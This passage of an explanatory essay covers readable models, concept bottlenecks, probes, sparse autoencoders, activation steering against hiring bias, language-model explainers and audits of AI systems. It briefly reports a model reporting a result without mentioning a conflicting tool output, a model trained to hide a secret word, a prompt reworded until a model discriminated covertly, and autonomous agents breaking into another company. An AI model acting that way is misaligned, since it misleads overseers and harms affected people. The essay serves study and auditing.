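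Such an edit is simple but not always sufficient. The software learned all the curves together, so if people with many missed payments also tend to have high debts, the debt curve may have compensated for the kink. In that case, the lender should retrain the model and compare the two versions. Separate curves also can't represent a penalty that applies only when high debts and a missed payment occur together. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, but 30 features form 435 pairs, and a model that used them all would be hard to read.

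Rudin gives an example of how reading a model can help. Her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the results, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

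### Why an accurate readable model may exist

Rudin suggests a legal ban on using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable alternatives are. She expects resistance from companies that charge for each prediction, since few customers would keep paying for a three-line model. The ban would change little, however, unless accurate readable models usually exist.

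The argument that they do starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. A finite dataset often allows many different models that are about equally accurate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define the Rashomon set as all the models f in a large class F whose error on the training data is close to the lowest achievable:

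error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ

The Rashomon ratio r is the share of F that belongs to this set. Suppose that k models in F are readable and scattered through it at random. The chance that at least one of them is in the set is then roughly 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. With 500 readable models, this chance is 99.3% if r = 1% and 39% if r = 0.1%.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random scattering is artificial. Their more realistic proof instead assumes that every good complex model has a readable one close to it, and that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain several readable models. The first assumption fails if repayment depends on combinations of facts that no short list of rules can approximate. The second fails if error is measured by the number of wrong decisions, because a tiny change in score can move an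 applicant across the threshold. Lenders also care about accuracy on future applicants, and no one can compute in advance which models will achieve it.

They then examined 38 public tabular datasets, with θ set at five percentage points. To estimate the ratios, they sampled 250,000 decision trees for each of several splits of every dataset. On the datasets with the largest ratios, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, performed within about 5% of one another. Lenders can use this as an easy test. If several ordinary algorithms are nearly equally accurate on their data, a search for a readable model is probably worth the effort.

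But even the "large" ratios were around 10⁻³⁷ per cent. If readable models were scattered at random, one would need more than 10³⁹ of them to expect one to be good, far more than the 17 trillion scorecards above. So the case depends on the assumption that readable models lie close to good ones, which is plausible for loan files but much less so for photographs. A tolerance of five points also matters to applicants, because it permits 500 more wrong decisions per 10,000 of them.

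*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, helps explain why lending and criminal justice often have large Rashomon ratios. Noisier data lead to larger ratios because of the way practitioners train models on them. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on later illness or job loss, which no application form can record and a complex model can't predict any better than a scorecard.

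### Deciding from named concepts

Scorecards and curves need features that already mean something. If a lender works from raw bank statements, or a hospital from x-rays, the inputs are thousands of transactions or pixels, and a weight on each would tell nobody anything. A *concept bottleneck model* makes the decision in two stages. A network g first estimates a list of named concepts from the raw input, and a second function f then decides from those estimates alone:

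input x → concepts ĉ = g(x) → decision f(ĉ)

For the lender, the concepts might include "regular salary" and "gambling". If the network has failed to detect the applicant's salary because her employer pays through an agency, an employee can correct that entry and see at once whether the decision changes.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One model graded arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The x-ray model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and the bird model was somewhat less accurate. When the researchers tried to read the same clinical concepts from inside an ordinary network, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the x-ray model.

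The researchers tested corrections by replacing the model's concept estimates with the true values. On x-rays graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models needed several corrections before they improved much. No radiologist took part in this test, and the true values came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment shows what correct interventions can do but not how often people would make them.

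The benefit also depended on the training. Koh and colleagues could train the two stages separately, with the second stage learning from true concept values, or together, by minimising

error in the decision + λ × error in the concepts

Training the stages together with a very low λ made the estimates drift away from the concepts they were named after. Replacing those estimates with the true values then made the grades slightly less accurate. Training the stages separately gave the best results when all ten concepts were corrected, but slightly worse results when none were.

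Concepts can also carry hidden information, a problem called *concept leakage*. The second stage receives exact numbers, so "regular salary" might be 0.81 for an applicant from one neighbourhood and 0.83 for one from another. If the neighbourhood helps to predict repayment, joint training can encode it in the second decimal place. An employee who reads "regular salary: 0.8" would not notice, and correcting the value to 1 would also erase the hidden signal. Training the stages separately does not reward this encoding. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another remedy, a training penalty that limits how much information the concepts can carry. In simulated corrections on bird photographs, accuracy rose with each group of concepts corrected.

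A complete list of concepts matters more when leakage is prevented. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the list doesn't cover. Developers can preserve that information by adding a side channel from the input to the decision, but Koh and colleagues warned that this makes corrections unreliable, since the side channel may still carry the network's original estimate of a concept that someone has corrected.

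### Named concepts in a language model

The side channel is central to Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Its release post, *Steerling-8B*, presents it as the first model that can trace any word it generates to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to its training data. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), explains the design. A language model computes an internal vector for each position in a text and uses it to score every possible word. Steerling splits that vector into three parts, so that

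score of a word = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known part covers more than 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs named in advance. Guide Labs used software to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The unknown part has three times as many concepts, which the model formed during training and nobody named. The remainder holds whatever the other two parts don't cover.

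The sum is exact, so a user can read off how much each named concept added to a word's score. This is a stronger guarantee than a post-hoc method can give, but it falls short of what Rudin asks for. In the company's measurements, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the scores' total size. Madsen and colleagues could have raised this to 100% by removing the remainder, but they kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it. The network that determines which concepts are present is also as unreadable as any other, as in the x-ray models.

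Steering the model through its concepts proved harder than reading them. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 concepts on a late checkpoint from the main training run, with another language model grading the texts from 0 to 2. Strengthening a concept inside the model brought it out slightly more than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, did not become active at any strength. The researchers attributed the problems to the absence of such interventions in training, so they included some in a further training phase.

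An outside test of the released model was discouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could recognise, from descriptions, patients who needed urgent help. Of 132 urgent cases written by a physician, it caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers selected the 20 concepts most associated with that type of emergency and set them to one of five fixed levels. The best level corrected 17 of the misses but spoiled 25 of the correct answers. Doing the same to randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, and the difference between the two sets of results could easily be chance. Oddly, the best level was zero, which switched the emergency concepts off.

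The test was hard for Steerling. Software chose the concepts by comparing the model's hits with its misses, though a doctor might have picked others, and the researchers judged the free-text answers by searching for keywords. The contrast with the x-ray experiment is still informative. Radiologists use bone spurs and joint space to grade arthritis, and Koh and colleagues trained their model to compute the grade only from those concepts. Steerling's concepts come from a general library of topics and styles, and it was never required in training to base a triage decision on them. A lender who wants corrections to work would do better to copy the x-ray model, with a short list of concepts that loan officers already use and no side channel.

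## The case for reading and adjusting the inside of language models

Most language models have no short list of named concepts that an employee could read and correct. Operators still use them to screen job applicants, sort insurance claims and decide which posts to remove. They cannot provide a formula for these decisions, because the input is a whole CV or claim file and billions of weights contribute to the answer.

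Interpretability researchers study the numbers a language model computes between the input and the answer. They argue that engineers can inspect and steer the model by reading and changing these numbers. If some of them encode an applicant's sex, for example, an engineer may be able to find and change them so that the decision no longer depends on it.

### Finding a concept inside a model

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand, and every layer of the network updates that list. These lists are the model's *activations*. Each list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. For example, the activations for CVs with a man's name may lie, on average, further along a certain direction than those for the same CVs with a woman's name. Researchers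 find this direction by averaging the activations of each group and subtracting one average from the other, a method called *difference in means*.

A *linear probe* learns the direction from labelled examples. The software fits a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation h. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, h·w. As in the loan example, it then converts the score into a probability, here the probability that the concept is present. An auditor could train a probe to detect whether a claims model has inferred that a claimant is an immigrant, even if immigration status isn't in the file.

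A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It performs two steps:

z = σ(h·W₁ + b₁)

ĥ = z·W₂ + b₂

The first turns the activation h into a much longer list z, in which σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The second rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × number of non-zero entries in z

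so the software has to rebuild each activation from a handful of entries. Researchers hope that each entry, called an *SAE feature*, will then stand for one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which roughly ten were active at a time. Unlike a lender's features, these are internal quantities that nobody defined in advance, and researchers usually have another language model label them afterwards.

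An *attribution graph* traces how SAE features lead to a particular answer. The software estimates how much the answer would change if each active feature were slightly stronger, and draws the main influences as arrows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give an example from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491, but rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from the model's own earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. An auditor might use a similar graph to investigate why a claims model ignored a document in the file, although the graph only estimates the causes.

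### Removing a direction, in two dimensions

Steering a language model from the inside means changing its activations while it runs. To strengthen a concept, an engineer adds a multiple of the concept's direction, w, to the activations, h, giving h + αw. Removing a concept takes slightly more arithmetic.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 5) for CVs with men's names and (2, 1) for CVs with women's names. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, u = (0.6, 0.8). One CV with a man's name produces (6, 3), so its position along u is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. The same CV with a woman's name produces (3, −1), which is at position 1.

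The two group averages lie at positions 7 and 2, and the midpoint is 4.5. The engineer moves both CVs there:

(6, 3) − (6 − 4.5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.1, 1.8)

(3, −1) − (1 − 4.5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.1, 1.8)

Later layers now receive identical numbers for both, so they must produce the same result for both. If those layers added each person's two numbers and a total above 5 led to an invitation, the man would have scored 9 and the woman 2 before the edit, and both would score 6.9 after it.

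The engineer could also delete the direction by moving both CVs to position 0. They would again be equal, at (2.4, −1.8), but their score would be 0.6 and the system would reject them both. Position 0 is well outside the model's normal range, so moving activations to the midpoint is usually safer. In a real model, a name also shifts the activations in ways that a single direction doesn't capture, so the edit narrows the gap but doesn't fully close it.

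### The hiring experiment

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried the midpoint edit on models that screened job applicants. They took 111 real CVs of IT workers and made versions that differed only in signals of race and sex, such as name and pronouns. The models decided whether to interview each candidate. Because the qualifications were identical, any difference in interview rates between versions counted as bias. Three of the main models were commercial (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

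Karvonen and Marks included one of four anti-bias instructions in every prompt, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The instructions seemed to work in a bare prompt, where the open-weight models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than about two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. The commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The gap reached 15 points with some combinations of model, company and instruction.

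Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The diversity passages in Meta's text seem not to have been the main cause, because deleting them made little difference. An employer could not easily predict when a gap would occur. It disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Race and sex never appeared in the written reasoning.

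Removing names from the CVs would not have been enough. In another test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymised CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. (A college can signal other things too, such as prestige.)

For the internal edit, the researchers calculated the race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial texts. They scaled each number by how much it usually varies, then moved the activations to the midpoint at every token and in every layer. The gaps in the four open-weight models typically fell below 1 point and never reached 2.5. The edit also worked in the college test, although the directions came from texts about other people in other situations.

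The edit had side effects, which varied a great deal between models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Correct on MMLU, before → after | Candidates accepted in the realistic setting, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

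Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but this can hardly explain all of the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Raising the acceptance rate of the less favoured half of the candidates by 12 points would raise the average by only 6, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The edit must also have made the model more likely to accept candidates in general. An employer would therefore have to check how many people the edited system accepts, as well as whether it treats groups alike.

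The experiment covered two racial groups and two sexes, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use. The models are also more than a year old. But a later study supports the finding that instructions are an unreliable remedy. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it covered rated women as more qualified but recommended lower pay for them, and that two prompt-based remedies were ineffective.

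### Where prompting and simpler tools win

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of steering methods, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It used two small Gemma-2 models to test how well various methods could detect 500 concepts in a text and bring them into a model's answers. Another language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2, giving a low overall grade if an answer left out the concept, ignored the user's instruction or read badly. The detection score is the chance that a method scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it.

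| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting the model for the concept worked far better than adding the concept to its activations. The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that is useful for detecting a concept may not be useful for steering the model toward it. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following the user's instructions.

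These results are compatible with the hiring experiment because the tasks differ. Developers train language models to follow requests such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge", which gives prompting an advantage in AxBench. To follow an anti-bias instruction, a model must ignore information it has already read, and models often failed to do this in realistic prompts. The midpoint edit also moves activations towards values that are normal for the model, whereas adding a concept can push them well outside that range. AxBench is good evidence against using internal steering to add a topic or style, but it provides little evidence about using it to remove the influence of a name.

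The evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is broader. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported how well different methods detected harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained detectors on some of the tricks people use to disguise such requests and tested them on others. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar tricks. A single SAE feature couldn't properly separate harmful from harmless requests in the training examples, and a combination of about 20 did noticeably worse than the probes on new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

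In one practical use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), their features quickly showed that the harmful and harmless examples in a dataset differed in irrelevant formatting, such as closing brackets, which a detector could have learned instead of harmfulness. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on such problems with simpler methods.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from features that don't match the real ones, so an auditor who finds no "ethnic origin" feature in an SAE has learned little about whether the model uses ethnic origin. This doesn't affect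 the hiring result, which relied on difference in means.

### Better steering, and bias that outputs don't show

Jørgensen and Hansen replied that AxBench had treated SAEs unfairly by relying on poor labels. They relabelled the features by matching them with the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With some sets of tags, the SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA, though prompting was still better. They still call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in production.

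The damage occurs partly because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. If the first number in the two-dimensional example also recorded years of experience, the edit would have changed that number from 6 to 5.1 for one CV and from 3 to 5.1 for the other.

Some newer methods search directly for changes that reduce bias. *DSO* (2025) describes one that uses trial and error to find which internal values to adjust, and changes less than 0.005% of a model's parameters. It reports that earlier steering methods reduced occupational gender bias in language models only modestly and lowered performance more. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), steering beat LoRA on every bias measure in six models, but it reduced the preference for standard American English by only 7–21%. Social biases may also be harder to locate than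 other kinds. In *CogBias* (2026), probes on two models with about 70 billion parameters detected several families of reasoning bias almost perfectly but were less accurate and less consistent on social biases.

A mortgage experiment suggests why auditors might look inside a model even when its decisions seem fair. Two Bank of England researchers, writing in a personal capacity, gave open-weight models 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in names associated with Black or white Americans (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*). Approval rates were equal, but inside the main model, Gemma-3 12B, the average difference between the representations of the paired applications grew from layer to layer. When the researchers multiplied that difference and added it back in the middle layers, almost all the affected decisions flipped. Pushing in the opposite direction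 had much less effect.

Tripathy and Buckmann tried strengths of up to 40 times the average difference, far more than a name on a form would produce, so this test alone doesn't show that the model would treat real applicants unequally. Their prompt experiment is more worrying, because a second language model reworded the instructions until the mortgage model discriminated against applicants with Black-associated names, without openly asking it to. An operator could therefore pass a fairness test with one prompt and discriminate with another. They could not trace the racial difference to particular SAE features, which fits the other evidence against that tool.

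### Descriptions in words

The output of SAEs and attribution graphs is itself hard to interpret, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. Two newer methods use language models to translate activations into sentences.

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how developers further train a language model on prompts containing placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary language, with the other model's activations inserted at the placeholders. The answers can be vague or invented. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training but still found frequent inventions. In one test, an oracle had to name a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, and single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When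 the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers given at least eight times, 94.3% were right, but only about a fifth of cases produced such an answer. A negative answer is also weak evidence, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to detect particular concepts.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has the same basic structure as an SAE but uses ordinary English in place of the learned list of features, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it. One language model describes an activation h in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise

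‖h − rebuilt(description(h))‖²

so the first model earns a higher reward when its description contains what the second needs. Their NLAs captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. Well before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An audit could similarly trace one strange decision to a cause that the developer can fix.

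Engineers can also steer with an NLA by editing the description and adding the resulting change to the activation. In a description of a half-finished poem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words, and the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Broad themes are more reliable, especially if they recur across neighbouring tokens.

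In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by rewarding accuracy in a short final phase of training. Rewarding it throughout training made the descriptions vaguer. They also found that an NLA can reveal inferences that a model doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B, a small model, identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. Such descriptions would be useful evidence to someone auditing a hiring system that the model had inferred a candidate's origin.

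NLAs have so far been less helpful for finding out what would have changed a decision, which is what matters most to a refused applicant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a later study by Karvonen, Marks and others, tests explanations by editing a prompt and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other activation-based methods predicted these changes no better than a method that read only the transcript. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant would have got the interview with another name would do better to change the name and run the model again, which requires only black-box access.

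### Who can use these tools

An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can train probes, edit activations and use the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for popular open models. An employer that rents a commercial model usually receives only its text output. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but tested their edit only on open-weight models. The developer of a commercial model would have to make the edit or give someone else the necessary access. Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit its models before release.

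A rejected applicant cannot use any of these tools herself. The employer could tell her that it had removed the influence of sex from its screening model, but she would need someone with access to the model to check this.

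## The case for independent audits and cryptographic proof

Most people could not evaluate the model used to refuse them even if the operator gave them a copy. One response is to leave inspection to bodies with the authority and skill to do it, and to require operators to prove that they followed their own rules. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) made this case in *Accountable Algorithms*, when many legal scholars were calling for operators to publish their source code. They argued that publication is often neither sufficient nor necessary.

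Publishing source code is insufficient partly because even experts struggle to predict from the code what a program will do. In 2014, programmers found a security flaw called Heartbleed in software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The code was public, but the flaw had been there for more than two years, according to Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*. With machine learning, the code may contain only the training procedure. A lender could publish the program that fits its loan formula without revealing that a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by half a point. A refused applicant also can't tell whether the lender used the published program in her case.

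An operator can prove particular facts about a program while keeping the program secret, so publishing it is often unnecessary. This matters for decisions such as which tax returns to audit, because tax cheats could exploit a published rule.

Kroll and colleagues also doubted that people could police a system by each checking the decision about them. If a lender quietly approves a manager's friend who scored −0.8, the friend has no reason to complain. Discrimination often shows only when someone compares many applicants. They wanted operators to first demonstrate *procedural regularity*, meaning that the operator announced a set of rules and applied them consistently in every case, though the rules themselves might still be bad.

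### What X published

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has released parts of its recommendation code several times since 2023. The code determines which posts appear in a user's "For you" feed, and therefore how many people see each post.

For each post and each viewer, a trained model estimates the probability of various reactions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In the version of August 2026, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and reporting the post −234, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 4% chance of liking a post, 0.2% of replying, 0.05% of copying the link and 0.003% of reporting it. These four reactions contribute

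0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.002 + 20 × 0.0005 − 234 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.033

Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a note explaining that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like.

| | March 2023 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for reactions | Published, in a separate file | Withheld | Published |
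| Trained ranking model | Withheld | Withheld | Small demonstration version only |
| Users' data | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld, with artificial data as a substitute |
| Rules that limit a post's visibility | Mostly withheld | Mostly withheld | Published, without the classifiers' prompts |

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that the weights were the most informative part of Twitter's 2023 release. They were not in the code because the company changed them too often. The code showed that the software multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but outsiders couldn't tell how many extra readers this brought them. Robison (2023) reported in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’* that the code also contained labels for groups of users, which Elon Musk, the company's owner,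 said he hadn't known about.

The January 2026 release was less useful. X left out the weights "for security reasons", and a researcher who simulates social networks complained that he had the algorithm's code but not the model needed to run it, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The new ranking model also replaces many of the rules engineers had previously written. If it favours one political side, that preference is now in the trained model rather than in readable code, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out.

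The August release restored the weights and added the visibility rules. A blogger who read the code that detects coordinated spam found that it skips replies under posts by anyone with fewer than 1,000 followers, and exempts accounts with the grey badge that X gives to governments (Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026)). X hadn't announced these policy choices, and outsiders could find them only because it published the code. X withheld the instructions for the language model that looks for the spam, "to reduce gameability".

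Nobody outside X can confirm that this code runs the live service. Musk promised in July to invite third parties to check whether it does, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). A tool that X began testing alongside the August release may be more helpful than the code to an author whose posts have stopped reaching people. It shows users the labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility, according to Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026).

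Researchers learned more about political effects from users' feeds than from the published code. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an analysis of feeds that volunteers supplied in February 2023, the month before the first code release. Compared with a chronological feed, the algorithm boosted the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of other accounts, for Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The published code could not have revealed this, because the effect depends on the trained model and on how millions of people behave. But research access to Twitter's data became very expensive around the time of the first release, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP.

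### Levels of access

An auditor with official authority can ask for more than code. The levels of access below usually build on one another, except that an operator can hand over documents without giving any access to the model.

| What the auditor sees | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Submitting invented applications and comparing approval rates |
| Scores | Measuring how close each decision was and how much each feature moved it |
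| Internal values | Testing whether the model has inferred sex or ethnic origin |
| Parameters | Searching systematically for failures, and retraining a copy to see what changes |
| Training data | Finding missing groups, wrong records and biased past decisions |
| Documents and logs | Finding out who chose the threshold, which version decided a case and how often staff overrode it |

Even seeing scores, rather than only decisions, helps an auditor a great deal. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score above 0 but secretly subtracts 0.1 from every woman's score. A woman who would otherwise have scored −0.8 is refused either way, so an auditor who changes the sex on her application and sees only two refusals learns nothing about the penalty. The penalty changes the outcome only for women who would otherwise have scored between 0 and 0.1. An auditor who can see scores would find it with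 a single pair of applications that differ only in sex.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known argument for giving auditors deeper access to AI systems in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has to guess which inputs will cause failures. An auditor with access to the model's parameters can calculate which change to an input would alter the output most, and search in that direction. Auditors can also examine components separately and trace a failure to its cause. Documents and training data help them decide where to look. To protect trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the parameters.

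Kroll and colleagues likewise considered black-box testing the weakest available method, because it can show that an output changed but not why. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that how much the deeper levels of access add in practice depends on what the auditor is looking for.

### Who has access now

European law gives researchers the strongest rights to data from online platforms. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator checks that they are independent, can keep the data safe and are studying a "systemic risk", such as a threat to elections or public health. It then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for a change to the request if providing the data would expose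 trade secrets or create serious security weaknesses. Applications opened in October 2025. Two months later, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The earlier, voluntary arrangements with platforms often disappointed researchers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which platforms delayed access repeatedly, supplied data with errors that undermined published work, or changed the algorithm during a study without telling the researchers.

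The Act gives users much less. As Onyx Digital Intelligence reads it, a platform that reduces a post's visibility must give the author a statement of reasons and must describe the main parameters of its recommendations in plain language. These provisions don't require the platform to show anyone its source code, prompts or weights.

Article 40 doesn't cover lenders and employers because they are not platforms. Article 74 of the AI Act lets the authorities that supervise high-risk systems demand documentation and training data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have been insufficient. For credit and recruitment, these powers will matter little until the postponed rules take effect in December 2027. New York City already requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The audit compares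 selection rates or scores between groups, which requires no access to the model's internals.

Some AI companies have voluntarily gone further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto publication. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

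These terms are much better than those of an earlier inquiry, held after OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. But even the new agreements cover only the risks of the developers' own models. An employer that uses one of these models to rank CVs adds its own prompt, data and cut-off, which the embedded evaluators don't inspect.

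### Sealing a rule in advance

Cryptography lets someone check some claims about a model without having access to it. The operator first publishes a *commitment*, a short code computed from a file, such as the model, and a random secret number called an opening key. It keeps the file and key private. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the operator can't find a different file and key that produce the same code.

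If a court later orders the operator to open the commitment, the operator hands over the file and key, and the court repeats the calculation. An operator facing a complaint therefore can't replace a discriminatory rule with a neutral one and claim to have used the neutral one all along. It could still refuse to open the commitment or say it has lost the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court then assume the worst.

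A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the checker that a statement about the sealed contents is true without revealing anything else about them. In the scheme that Kroll and colleagues describe, the operator makes separate commitments to the decision rule, the person's data and the outcome, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives that outcome.

For the loan formula, most of the mathematics fits in a few lines. The lender takes the scorecard version, 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 × missed payments, and seals each weight w by publishing

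C(w, r) = gʷ × hʳ

where r is a random key, g and h are fixed public numbers, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. Multiplying two commitments adds the hidden weights, and raising a commitment to a power multiplies its hidden weight. The refused applicant can therefore use the figures in her file (30, 12 and 2) to combine the three published commitments into a commitment to her own total:

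C₁³⁰ × C₂¹² × C₃² = C(2 × 30 − 3 × 12 − 10 × 2, R) = C(4, R)

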